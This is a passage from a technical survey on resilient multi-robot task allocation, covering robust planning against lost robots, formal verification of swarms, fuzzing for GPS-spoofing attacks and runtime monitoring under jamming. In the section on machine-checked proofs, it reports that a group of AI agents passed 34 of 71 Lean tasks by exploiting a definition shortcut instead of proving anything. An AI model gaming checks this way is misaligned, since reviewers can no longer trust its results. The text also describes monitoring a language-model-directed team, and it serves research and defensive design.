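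In a simulation with 10 drones, 50 moving targets and four disabled cameras per round, the local groups tracked an average of 18.8 targets and the central version tracked 17.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The local groups also planned about 60 times faster, though Zhou and colleagues estimated this by dividing the total computing time by the number of groups. In simulations with up to 100 drones, local planning was 10 to 100 times faster, and tracking remained close to the central version's. The attacker in these larger simulations used a greedy rule, so a better attack might have done more harm.

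Each group prepares for all $k$ attacks because it can't tell how many will hit it. In an example with 15 robots in five groups and $k=2$, nine robots become bait, while a central planner would choose two. Bait robots choose their routes without considering each other's, so too many of them may watch the same targets.

An improved version lets each bait robot compare its best route with those of robots up to three radio hops away. A robot that isn't among the best $k$ in that neighborhood can't be among the best $k$ in the whole team, so its group can plan for one fewer attack. This version tracked significantly more targets in tests with 20 and 100 drones.

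### Guessing how many robots will be lost

All these algorithms need a value for $k$, which an operator usually has to guess. Ishat-E-Rabban and Tokekar planned for six losses among 15 robots and then varied the actual number. Their methods beat the bait method when six or fewer robots failed, but their relative performance dropped sharply when more did. They conclude that guessing too high is better than guessing too low. But every plan they tested assumed six losses, so the test doesn't show how much better a plan with the right number would have been.

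Overestimating the number of attacks can reduce the number of targets tracked. In the tests with local groups, the improved version tracked more targets by preparing for fewer attacks. In the extreme case, a planner that expects to lose every robot makes them all bait, and each picks the best route for itself. Zhou and colleagues prove that this rule guarantees $1-\nu$ of the best value, twice their guarantee for the group method. Despite the stronger guarantee, it tracked fewer targets in their simulations.

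They also suggest a way to plan without knowing $k$. Each group makes a plan for every possible number of losses, tests each plan against every possible number, and keeps the one with the best average result. This average treats losing the whole group as being as likely as losing nobody, which would be far too pessimistic for most missions. An operator with failure records could weight the average by how often each number of losses has occurred.

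### What spare capacity costs

In the two-drone example, the drones see two fewer targets under the robust plan when nothing goes wrong. If an attacker removes drone 1 with probability $p$, the average number of targets seen is $12-10p$ under the greedy plan and $10-p$ under the robust plan. The robust plan is better on average only if $p$ is above 22 percent. If a breakdown is equally likely to hit either drone, the robust plan is better on average only if the chance of a breakdown is above 36 percent. An operator who can't accept seeing only two targets may still prefer the robust plan at lower risks.

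In their 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues found that the robust plans lost the smallest share of their value in an attack. They conclude that these plans would also do better on average if attacks came half the time. The share lost can't establish this, because it doesn't include how many targets a plan covers before an attack. For example, a plan that falls from 20 targets to 9 loses 55 percent, and one that falls from 12 to 10 loses 17 percent, but if attacks came half the time, the first would average 14.5 targets and the second 11.

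The number of spare robots needed also depends on whether robots can move after a loss. Suppose five sites need one robot each, and every site must stay covered after the loss of any two robots. If robots can't change sites, the team needs 15, three per site, because an attacker could remove both robots from a site with two. If any robot can take over any site, seven are enough. But the spare robots must then learn of the loss and arrive in time, which is hard if the attacker also jams the radio.

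### Backups at the task, nearby or on call

Amanda Prorok's work on redundant assignment deals with uncertain travel times instead of an adversary. She assigns several robots to the same task to raise the chance that one arrives in time. Each extra robot raises that chance by less than the one before, and if one flooded road delays them all, the extra robots add almost nothing.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* tests a less wasteful arrangement, in which potential helpers do useful work near a task that may need them. In its simulated disaster, three robots search buildings and three clear debris. A search robot may need a debris robot's help if its path is blocked. Each of the three search tasks is worth 400 points, and each of the seven debris tasks is worth 100. The table gives averages over 40 random layouts in which search robots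 had a fairly long time to look for a way around blockages.

| Approach | Search deadlines missed (of 3) | Debris deadlines missed (of 7) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few backups | 0.72 | 0.41 | 17.3% |
| Many backups | 0.00 | 1.41 | 7.4% |
| Helpers working nearby | 0.00 | 1.01 | 5.3% |

Assigning many backups protected every search task but left more debris tasks unfinished. Relying on helpers working nearby protected the search tasks equally well and left fewer debris tasks unfinished. However, a central computer planned all the assignments, and no robot was lost or attacked. A jammer could also block the call for help that nearby helpers rely on, which a backup already at the task wouldn't need.

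In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team of drones tracks moving targets among hidden danger zones that disable cameras or radios, either temporarily or permanently. The team becomes more cautious in proportion to the share of drones currently disabled, rather than planning for a fixed number of losses. Drones that can still communicate plan together, while an isolated drone plans alone. A drone that permanently loses its radio stops tracking and circles the danger zone so that its teammates can see where it is.

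The method kept track of the targets in simulations and in flights with three small drones, while a simulated team that didn't react to failures lost them. That team was an easy baseline to beat, and the method's results were broadly similar to those of an earlier adaptive planner. The operator still has to choose how much risk to accept. In a 600-step simulation with three danger zones, the team kept tracking to the end only at the most cautious setting. The zones are fixed, and the team learns of each one only after the zone has disabled a drone. An adversary that chose which drones to attack could keep hitting the ones the team needed most.

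### Losses the model leaves out

The formula $f(S\setminus A)$ removes only a robot's contribution. In the tests with local groups, a drone with a disabled camera could still relay messages. If a drone crashes, the survivors may lose contact with each other because it can no longer relay their messages.

*Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with $k$-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* describes an eight-robot plan that ignored communication, in which 36 of the 56 possible three-robot losses would have split the network. A planner that also required enough spare links produced a plan whose network would have stayed connected after any of the 56 losses. With very sparse teams, the worst removal still split the network in 12.5 percent of planning cycles, compared with 24.7 percent without the requirement. The proof assumes that the team starts each cycle with enough spare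 links, which sparse teams probably often lacked. Sparse teams also tracked somewhat fewer targets under the requirement, while denser teams tracked almost as many as without it.

The model also suits monitoring tasks better than deliveries, where duplicated work can waste scarce supplies. If the lost robot was carrying the only medical kit, none of the remaining robots can complete the delivery.

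A robot that overstates its value and then does nothing fits the model fairly well. Its false claim gets it chosen as bait, so its teammates plan as if it weren't there, as long as $k$ is large enough to cover all such robots. A robot that stays and sends false sightings is harder to plan for. Two watchers per target are enough if one crashes, but a majority vote needs three to outvote one that sends false reports.

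## Proofs and model checking of swarm behavior

Simulations cover only a sample of possible runs. Lott and Honary ran 112,500 simulated missions across 500 layouts, but a different layout might cause a failure that none of those did. Verifying a property means showing that it holds in every possible run of a mathematical model. A model checker does this by automatically searching all the model's states. Alternatively, a person or a program can write a proof, and a computer can check each step. With either method, the result applies to real robots only as far as they behave like the model.

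### Three properties written out

Logicians write properties of this kind with two symbols. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". The property that no task is claimed twice is then

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{claim}_{i,t} \wedge \text{claim}_{j,t})$$

for every task $t$ and every two different robots $i$ and $j$, where $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and".

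An auction can violate this property even when it works as designed. In the earlier CBAA example, agents 1 and 3 both claimed task A until the second exchange of messages. Putting $\mathbf{F}$ in front of the formula gives a weaker property, which requires only that conflicts eventually stop for good. That may be enough for photographing roofs. If no two robots should deliver medical kits to the same address, a designer could keep the strict form but replace "claims" with "has set out for".

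The property that every task is eventually done is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{open}_t \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{done}_t).$$

The requirement that every task is eventually finished sets no time limit, so a task finished after a hundred years satisfies it. The requirement can also fail if the network may lose every message forever, so a proof often has to assume that a message eventually arrives if the sender keeps resending it.

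The third property limits the chance of missing a deadline, here to 1 percent:

$$P_{\max}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{late}_t\,] \leq 0.01$$

A model may leave some choices open, such as which robot acts first. $P_{\max}$ is the probability of lateness under the choices that make it most likely, so an upper limit on $P_{\max}$ also holds for all other choices.

A model checker that finds a violation usually returns an example of it. For a double claim, the example is a short sequence of steps that ends with two agents owning the same task. For a task that never gets done, it can be a loop, such as the two-agent bidding cycle in CBBA.

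### Why checking each robot is not enough

Suppose every robot follows the rule "claim a task only if your table shows it as free". A checker can confirm that each robot always obeys. But if two robots read their tables at the same moment, both may see that task A is free and claim it. The team then breaks the first property even though each robot passes its own check. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) describe this as a general difficulty for swarm designers, who often can't predict the whole swarm's behavior from one robot's rules.

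The checker therefore has to consider joint states, each of which lists what every robot is doing at one moment. If each robot has 5 possible states, 10 robots have $5^{10}$ joint states, or 9,765,625. Each additional robot multiplies the number by five. Konur, Dixon and Fisher write in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* that PRISM, a model checker for systems with random events, can analyze models with up to $10^{10}$ states. That limit would allow at most 14 such robots.

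Robots that allocate tasks need many more than five states. If each robot also has a position on a 5-by-5 grid, it has 125 states, and ten robots have about $9 \times 10^{20}$ joint states. Modeling message loss adds more states. Ten robots have 90 one-way links, and recording only whether each link has a message in transit multiplies the total by $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

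If all robots follow the same rules, a model checker can often track just the number of robots in each state instead of the state of each robot. This method, called counting abstraction, reduces the number of joint states for $n$ robots with five states each from $5^n$ to $\binom{n+4}{4}$.

| Robots | Joint states, tracking each robot | Joint states, counting robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
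| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |
| 100 | about $8 \times 10^{69}$ | 4,598,126 |

Konur and colleagues applied probabilistic model checking to robots that search for food and bring it back to a nest. In their first study, a robot can be searching, grabbing food, depositing it, returning empty-handed or resting. A searching robot finds food with a set probability at each time step and gives up after 50 seconds. Food adds 250 units to the swarm's energy, while each robot uses 50 units per step when searching or grabbing. A journal paper, *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*, followed in 2012.

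In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm lost energy when the chance of finding food was below 0.5 per step and gained it when the chance was higher. Konur and colleagues then used PRISM to check teams of 100 to 500 robots. In one scenario, food became steadily scarcer over 10,000 seconds. The swarm started with 2 million units of energy, and the researchers confirmed that the total never fell below 1.9 million, whatever the team size.

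PRISM gave a probability of 0.59 that, from second 2,000 onward, the swarm would never have less energy than it started with. That figure covers all the team sizes and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, so it is not the probability for any one swarm.

The model also replaces chance with averages. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10 percent chance of finding food, exactly 2 robots in the model start grabbing. In a real swarm, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the 20 finds any. Because the model leaves out such runs, the checker misses them even though it searches every run of the model. The model also ignores the time robots spend avoiding each other. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) includes avoidance time in a similar model of a cloakroom, where robots search for carriers, pick them up and drop them off.

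Counting the robots in each state only partly suits task allocation. The first property is easy to express as a count, because it requires that at most one robot claims task A. But bids depend on each robot's position, battery and bundle, so few robots are ever in the same state. With 125 states per robot, counting still leaves more than 360 trillion joint states for a team of ten.

### Results for teams of any size

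A result for 10 robots may not hold for 11. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give the example of 10 flying robots that stay in formation until an eleventh joins. Parameterized verification treats the number of robots as unknown and checks whether a result holds for every team size, or every size above some threshold.

No program can verify every possible system for all numbers of agents. *Parameterized Verification of Round-based Distributed Algorithms via Extended Threshold Automata* (2024) notes that the problem is undecidable even for identical machines that pass a single bit around a ring. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017), Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues proved that no program can decide all safety properties of robots moving around a ring of unknown size if the robots act at different times, but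 that one can if they move in step.

Some useful cases remain solvable. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, represent a team of any size with one finite model. The model tracks a few robots individually and records which states the others occupy, but not how many are in each state. When a searching robot starts grabbing, for example, the model allows both that other robots are still searching and that none are. It therefore includes every run of every real team, plus some that no real team could produce. If a property holds in the model, it holds for every team, but a violation may be a false alarm.

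After finding a violation, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program searches for a cutoff, a team size whose result also applies to every larger team. They tested the program on the Alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot moves straight ahead while it has enough neighbors in radio range. If it loses them, it turns around, and when it finds them again, it makes a random 90-degree turn. They checked whether every robot knows it will keep regaining contact with the others, however long the swarm runs.

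On a 5-by-5 grid, the program found a cutoff of three robots. The property failed at that size, so it also fails for every larger team. Dixon and colleagues had already found the failure for three robots, but a direct search can't extend that result to all team sizes, and a direct check of seven robots ran out of time. Finding the cutoff took about 9 minutes, and checking the 177,243 states of the three-robot team took 15 seconds.

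In the failing run, three robots start on the same square, and two go east while the third goes west. After one step, the third robot is two squares away from the others and out of range, so it turns around. All three now move east at the same speed, so the third never catches up. If each robot picks one of four directions at random, there is a 19 percent chance that two go one way and the third goes the opposite way. The checker shows only that a failing run exists, not how likely it is.

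Cutoffs don't always exist, and the search for one may never end. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's paper on emergent properties describes a procedure that always finishes, because it looks for a threshold for one property at a time. For the Beta algorithm, another method of keeping robots together, they calculated a threshold of 16 and concluded that no team of 16 or more is certain to end up in one permanent cluster. They had not yet implemented the procedure in software.

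### Adding faults to the model

The same methods can include robots that malfunction. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio added a second type of robot to the Alpha model, one that could get stuck in one direction, turn the wrong way, miscount its neighbors or fail to change how it moves. Faults can occur at any step, so the search includes the worst possible timing. The working robots kept regaining contact in swarms of any size when one robot in four was faulty, but not when one in three was.

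In the 2015 study, however, the same property failed without any faults. The robots started differently in the later study: they were within range of each other and together faced every direction, which rules out the start with two robots going east and one west. The tolerance of one faulty robot in four therefore holds only for swarms that start this way, a condition that an operator who read only the verdict could miss.

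Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* combines faults, probabilities and teams of any size. Its robots also look for food. A resting robot starts searching with probability 0.5 per step, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3. A robot carrying food may drop it whenever it moves. They checked a deadline-like property, the chance that the swarm brings home at least two items within a set number of steps. The model had 2 million states and took about 400 seconds to build, and each check took about 5 seconds.

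The chance of success fell as robots dropped food more often, but allowing more time made up for much of the loss unless they dropped it every time. The calculation assumes the order of events most favorable to the swarm, so it gives an upper bound on the chance of success for a team of any size, not the lower bound that an operator with a deadline needs. The model also allows at most one fault per step. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) describe an earlier method that searches for the team size at which a time-limited property starts to hold. They tested it on an algorithm modeled on how ants cover an area.

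Designers also use these tools to create behavior. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend toward generating a robot's controller from a formal description of what the robot should do. The controller comes with a guaranteed probability of success, but the guarantee depends on the probabilities in the model. One planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks already uses probabilistic model checking.

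### Byzantine members and vote counts

A fixed list of faults can't cover everything a Byzantine robot might do. Protocols that tolerate such robots often wait for a certain number of matching messages, and a short argument can show why this works.

Suppose seven robots vote on who won task A, and at most two are Byzantine. Each honest robot votes for only one bidder, and accepts a winner only after it receives matching votes from five robots. If two honest robots accepted different winners, at least three of the seven robots must have voted for both. But only Byzantine robots vote for more than one bidder, and there are at most two of them. So the honest robots can't accept different winners, whatever the Byzantine robots send.

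The argument works for any team of $n$ robots with at most $f$ Byzantine members if a winner needs votes from more than $(n+f)/2$ robots. Any two groups of that size share more than $f$ robots, so two bidders could both win only if at least one honest robot voted twice. If all honest robots vote for the same bidder, their votes alone are enough when $n > 3f$. If they split their votes, there may be no winner, and the team then needs another round.

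Threshold automata are built to model protocols of this type, in which each step depends on how many messages a process has received. A program can check the protocol for all values of $n$ and $f$ that satisfy a condition such as $n > 3f$. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (2026) notes that threshold automata support Byzantine faults directly, unlike several other models for teams of any size. They also have dedicated software, such as the model checker ByMC.

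Auctions are harder to model as threshold automata. Methods for checking these automata usually require shared counters that only rise or only fall during a run, according to the 2024 paper on round-based algorithms. In CBBA, agents release tasks and bid again, so the number of agents that support a winner can rise and fall. The paper extends threshold automata to algorithms that repeat in rounds, which may suit auctions better.

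Most of this work concerns foraging, keeping a swarm together or general agreement, not task allocation. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio also verify swarms that form a common opinion. The Alloy study by Mirzaei and Esposito does cover a bidding protocol and an attacker that rebids, but only for very small teams.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a written proof line by line rather than searching states, so the proof can cover infinitely many team sizes and message orders. Writing such proofs used to take experts a long time, but AI now produces many of them.

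Machine-checked proofs now exist for two consensus protocols from 2026, though neither is for robots. *Hydrozoan* (2026) presents a protocol that tolerates a mixture of Byzantine and crashed members. Lean has checked its main theorems, including that the protocol keeps making progress. AI wrote the proofs, which run to thousands of lines, and people need to read only the definitions and theorem statements. For *Barnacle* (2026), a person needs to read about 1,900 lines, and only the computer needs to check the 2,000 lines of AI-written proof.

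The remaining reading is essential because Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If a model never creates any tasks, the property "every task is eventually done" is true but useless. To guard against such statements, *Barnacle* includes another 3,200 lines of worked examples that test every definition on concrete cases. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which a group of AI agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

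A correct statement can also describe the wrong protocol. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) outlines a system in which an AI agent designs a protocol, translates it into Lean and tries to prove properties that experts have chosen. Researchers still have to check by hand that the translation matches the protocol and its assumptions. A shared library of definitions makes this quicker because researchers can check the common parts once.

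*Bidirectionality is Necessary in Cellular Machines for Exact-Arrival Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026), which studies how to move many agents to their destinations, combines several kinds of evidence. Lean checked part of the argument and a Python program went through small cases, but an ordinary written argument connects the conditions in the Lean file to the general rules of movement. The paper therefore warns against describing its main theorem as verified in Lean without mentioning the written argument.

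*Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)* (2026) comes closer to working teams. It shows how to build a large swarm protocol from smaller ones and proves that the resulting machines eventually follow it. Eventual compliance may be good enough for a survey, but two robots could deliver the same medical kit before their behavior matches the protocol.

### Which assumptions an attacker breaks

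Each proof depends on assumptions that an attacker may be able to break.

| Common assumption | Attack that breaks it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| All robots follow the same rules | Hacking one robot | Counts per state no longer describe the team |
| At most $f$ members are Byzantine | Sybil identities | Honest robots accept two winners |
| Repeated messages eventually arrive | Continuous jamming | Tasks stay undone |
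| Messages are lost at random | Jamming chosen messages | Deadlines pass more often than calculated |
| Robots move on a small, open grid | Blocking a doorway | Robots can't reach their tasks |
| Robots know their true positions | Spoofing | Robots act on a state that isn't real |

Sybil identities are a particular problem for proofs about votes. In the seven-robot example, suppose one attacker controls three of the seven names. It can send one honest robot three votes for bidder 1 and another honest robot three votes for bidder 2. If two of the four honest robots vote for each bidder, both bidders reach five votes, and two robots may set out for the same task. The proof is still correct, but it assumes at most two Byzantine members, and the attacker controls three.

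Jamming does less harm to the same protocol. A jammer can keep a robot from receiving its fifth vote, so the team may never choose a winner. But it can't make honest robots accept two winners, because lost messages never add votes. The first property still holds under jamming, while the second and third don't. Knowing this, a designer can decide in advance what robots should do when no result arrives.

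Computed probabilities are more sensitive to assumptions about message loss. Suppose a model checker assumes independent losses and confirms that a message sent three times has less than a 2 percent chance of being missed. If losses come in bursts, the real chance can be many times higher at the same average loss rate, and a jammer that targets the message can push it close to 100 percent.

Models that simplify space miss other attacks. The grid in the Alpha studies wraps around, so a robot that leaves on one side returns on the other, and it has no walls, or doorways that an attacker could block. The 2015 model also leaves out collision avoidance. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) models continuous motion instead and proves some properties in well-controlled settings. The method struggled when the robots' starting positions were less certain, as they normally are after an attacker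 has interfered with the robots.

The list of faults in a model can omit a simple one. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a robot that worked perfectly except that its wheels didn't turn. The rest of the swarm stayed with it, so it held the whole group in place. A model in which robots either work or crash would not include this case, which an attacker could cause by disabling a single motor.

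A designer can add a suspected attack to the model and check again. Suppose a saboteur can win a task and never start it. The checker would quickly find a run in which the task has one owner and is never done. If the team reopens the task after 10 minutes but lets the saboteur bid again, the checker would find a loop in which the saboteur wins every time. If the team also bars a robot from any task it has already failed to start, two saboteurs can delay the task by at most 20 minutes before an honest robot gets it. But that limit assumes that the saboteurs can't return under new names, that the other robots hear when the task reopens, and that at least one honest robot can still do the task.

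## Testing, monitoring and certification of deployed swarms

A model checker can prove that a limit, such as the 20-minute delay, holds for a few robots in a simplified world. For dozens of robots with real radios and batteries, designers usually have to rely on testing before the mission and monitoring during it.

### What clean simulation runs establish

Suppose a team completes $n$ independent simulated missions without a failure. If each mission fails with probability $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

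$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a fleet running 100 missions a day would fail about once every three days. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. Lott and Honary's benchmark used the same 500 layouts for all of its 112,500 missions. If a failure depended only on the layout, completing every mission without it would count as only 500 tests, and the bound would be 0.6 percent.

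A bound on the crash rate from simulation applies only to conditions like those simulated, and an attacker can choose others. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated 15 drones flying past an obstacle. No drone crashed in 100 missions without an attack, which puts the crash rate under those conditions below 3 percent. When a program could falsify one drone's satellite position by 10 meters, it found a way to cause a crash in 94 of 100 missions.

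### Automated search for failures

Such programs use fuzzing, which means running software with many altered inputs to find failures. Random changes rarely hit the combination of drone, moment and duration that triggers a failure, so the search needs guidance.

Yao and colleagues' tools spoof one drone's satellite position to try to make a different drone crash. The attack exploits the way drones balance their goals. Under the Vicsek algorithm, which keeps drones in formation on the way to a destination, a drone will follow a neighbor that seems to drift right, even toward an obstacle. All drones receive the same false position for the spoofed drone, so protocols that expose contradictory messages don't help. Most spoofing detectors also don't flag errors below 10 meters, because they look like ordinary satellite error.

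Their original tool, SwarmFuzz, now called SwarmFuzzGraph, works in three steps:

1. It simulates the mission without an attack and records how close each drone comes to the obstacle.
2. It builds a graph of how strongly the drones influence each other. It picks a drone that passes close to the obstacle as the victim and an influential teammate as the one to spoof.
3. It varies the start and length of the spoofing, each time in the direction that brings the victim closer to the obstacle, for up to 20 tries.

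The testing tool found a crash in 49 percent of missions with five drones and a spoofing distance of 10 meters, compared with 8 percent for random search. It averaged 48.8 percent across swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones and two spoofing distances.

The same tool found nothing when Yao and colleagues ran it on the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which sends drones to explore an area full of obstacles. They then built SwarmFuzzBinary, which first simulates each pair of drones with no spoofing and with spoofing throughout the mission. If the victim passes an object on the left in one run and on the right in the other, some spoofing duration in between should make it hit the object, and the tool searches for that duration by repeatedly halving the range. SwarmFuzzBinary caused a collision or left a drone stuck in an average of 86.5 percent of Olfati-Saber missions. On the Vicsek algorithm, however, its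 searches took about four times as long as the older tool's.

A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Someone who had only the first tool could have approved an algorithm that fails in most missions. The simulations also left out wind, so they don't show how often the attacks would work outdoors.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* extends the search to other false data. It found five design flaws in two collision-avoidance algorithms, using two simulators and small real drones. A single false data injection could push robots off course or make them collide.

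### Faults in a bidding allocator

Other tools test a swarm by sending in an intruding drone, without altering the swarm's data. Jung, Ahad and colleagues tested four swarm algorithms this way for 24 hours each in *SWARMFLAWFINDER*. Their program measures how much the intruder affects each drone by rerunning a mission with individual factors changed, and it uses new patterns of influence to choose the next tests. A mission fails if a drone crashes into anything other than the intruder, or if the work takes more than twice as long as usual.

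The program found 42 flaws in four algorithms, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all of them. One of the four, SocraticSwarm, divides a search area by bidding. Three of its flaws concern unfinished tasks.

| Flaw | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed drones stay in the bidding | A crashed drone can win a task, and the team waits for it forever | Take tasks back from crashed drones |
| The deadline for a task is too long | An intruder can block a drone and hold up its task | Shorten the deadline |
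| Drones with nothing left to bid on drift off the map | The team waits for them | Give drones a stronger incentive to stay |

A consensus proof wouldn't rule out the first flaw, because it covers only agreement. The repair took only 10 lines of code.

Repairs can also interfere with each other. In Adaptive Swarm, which moves drones in formation, one repair made the group wait for stragglers and another made drones avoid obstacles more strongly. Each worked alone, but together they often left the swarm stuck. Jung and colleagues weakened two of the repairs and then found no failures in another 24 hours of testing. A team therefore needs a full new round of tests after each change, even one meant to make the swarm safer.

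What a search measures also affects which faults it finds. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores how far the swarm is from breaking rules on distance, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress, then moves an intruder to the position that lowers the score most. In 2,000 missions with four Adaptive Swarm drones, it caused 1,803 failures, compared with 1,521 for SwarmFlawFinder and 278 for random search. Without an intruder, 1 of 50 missions failed.

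RSFuzz found none of the three ways an older tool had found to stall or slow Adaptive Swarm. RSFuzz's score steered its search toward crashes, which ended missions before they could run out of time. A search for allocation failures would need a score that falls when tasks go undone or two robots do the same task. Otherwise it may find many collisions but miss a malicious robot that flies safely and does none of its tasks.

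### From the simulator to the field

A simulator can also misrepresent the robots. Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021) built Swarmbug, a tool that searches for settings that prevent crashes without changing the swarm's behavior much. For comparison, they also chose a setting by hand, raising the distance at which drones react to objects from 0.3 to 0.4. With that setting, 200 simulated missions ran without a crash, enough for an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the crash rate in simulation. When they tried it with six real drones in a small room, two collided.

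The value Swarmbug chose, 0.6, passed all 4,199 simulated tests and a real flight. The real drones wobbled around their planned paths, and this larger value left more room for the wobble. One flight per setting is too few to show how often either would fail, but the collision at the smaller value shows that the simulated bound didn't hold in real flight.

Field trials of large teams are expensive and therefore rare. DARPA, the US military's research agency, aimed its OFFSET program at teams of about 250 air and ground robots in cities, and held the last of its field experiments in 2021. Even ten flawless trials of one fixed system would show only that its failure rate is below 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Trials on this scale are better for finding problems that simulators leave out, such as radio shadows between buildings, than for estimating failure rates.

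### What a monitor can know

Runtime monitoring checks a team while it works. A robot can check its own battery and whether it has followed the bidding rules. It can't check alone whether a teammate has set out for the same task, because that also requires data from the teammate.

In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested runtime monitoring on a simulated surveillance team of four platforms directed by a language model. The team had joint rules, such as a limit on its total radio emissions. In all nine incidents where the team broke a rule, checks on individual platforms reported no problem. A central monitor that combined whatever reports arrived missed three of these incidents.

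The monitor missed the conflicts because it took the absence of a report to mean that there was no conflict. Suppose robot 1 reports that it has set out for task A. In one case, robot 2 also sets out for A, but a jammer blocks its report. In another, robot 2 stays where it is and has nothing to report. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it must output "conflict" or "no conflict" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

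Kekatos and colleagues prove that if an attacker can suppress reports and the evidence comes from at least two robots, a monitor that must return a verdict on time and never return a false one must be allowed to return "unknown". The proof doesn't apply if messages have a guaranteed maximum delay or the monitor can wait indefinitely, but neither condition holds for a jammed team with a deadline.

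### What each robot has to send

To keep "unknown" answers rare, the monitor must detect which reports are missing. In Kekatos and colleagues' design, each robot numbers its reports and regularly sends a short summary with its latest report number and the time. If the monitor has reports 1, 2 and 4, it can detect that report 3 is missing. If the most recent report is missing, the numbers show no gap, but the monitor can detect the loss from the next summary. If the summaries stop too, the monitor marks the robot as silent.

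The summaries took up only 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period, but removing them led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks.

| What robots send | False all-clears | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|
| All reports and summaries | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the reports and all summaries | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All reports, no summaries | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

In the second row, the monitor never gave false reassurance, but it never detected a violation either, so a team that saves bandwidth this way gets no help from the monitor.

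Duplicated tasks are easier to detect than abandoned ones. Genuine reports that two robots set out for task A prove a conflict, even if other reports are missing. To establish that no robot did task B, however, the monitor needs a complete account from every robot that could have done it.

A platform that leaves the team creates the same uncertainty. In another test, each of four platforms watched one sector, and one platform either left or lost contact while still watching. When the monitor treated silence as departure and dropped the sector from its checks, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it treated the silent platform as still present, it left unresolved 27 questions that the departure should have settled. Both problems disappeared when platforms reported their departures in the same numbered series as their other messages.

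Even complete evidence arrives late, so the monitor timestamps each answer with the latest moment for which it has data from every agent. At 10:05, for example, it might report that there were no conflicts up to 10:04. The delay averaged 4.3 monitoring steps in tests where Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a relay mid-mission. Under continuous jamming it can grow without limit, and an operator who overlooks the timestamp could mistake an old all-clear for a current one.

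The relay tests also showed that each platform should number its own reports and keep copies until the final monitor, not just the relay, has confirmed them. When the relay did the numbering, its destruction also erased any sign that reports were missing, and the loss could go unnoticed for the rest of the mission. When the platforms numbered their own reports, the team could detect the loss at their next contact, but could recover the missing reports only if the platforms had kept copies until the final monitor confirmed them.

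This design assumes that robots report honestly. A hacked robot can leave an event out of its numbered series, and only an independent witness could reveal the omission. The design also relies on a single final monitor. Methods that spread the monitoring over the team often assume better communication than a team under attack would have. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) assumes links that neither lose nor alter messages. *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (Danielsson and Sánchez, 2023) allows messages to arrive arbitrarily late but not to disappear. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) also assumes that no monitor is malicious.

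### Fallbacks and unfinished tasks

The team needs a rule for what to do when the answer is "unknown". If every robot stops, a jammer can halt the whole mission by silencing one robot. If every robot carries on, two may make the same medical kit delivery. The rule can depend on the task, so that robots keep photographing roofs but wait for confirmation before handing over a kit.

A fallback that only stops a robot safely leaves its task unresolved. Suppose a drone loses contact and lands while its teammates' tables still list it as the owner of a task to deliver a kit. If it hasn't collected the kit, a teammate can take over after a deadline. If it landed with the kit on board, the teammate has to fetch the kit first. If it delivered the kit but its report was lost, a second delivery would be a mistake, so someone should check with the recipient.

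The deadline is also a compromise. If deliveries normally take 6 to 10 minutes, a 7-minute deadline would take tasks away from many honest drones, while a 60-minute deadline would let a saboteur block a delivery for an hour.

Software agents often fall back on human approval. Nguyen and colleagues warn about systems that automatically approve a request if nobody answers in time, since an attacker could submit a dangerous request on a Friday evening. Refusing by default is safer, but it leaves the task undone until someone returns, so urgent tasks need a second person who can approve them.

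### Requirements for the whole swarm

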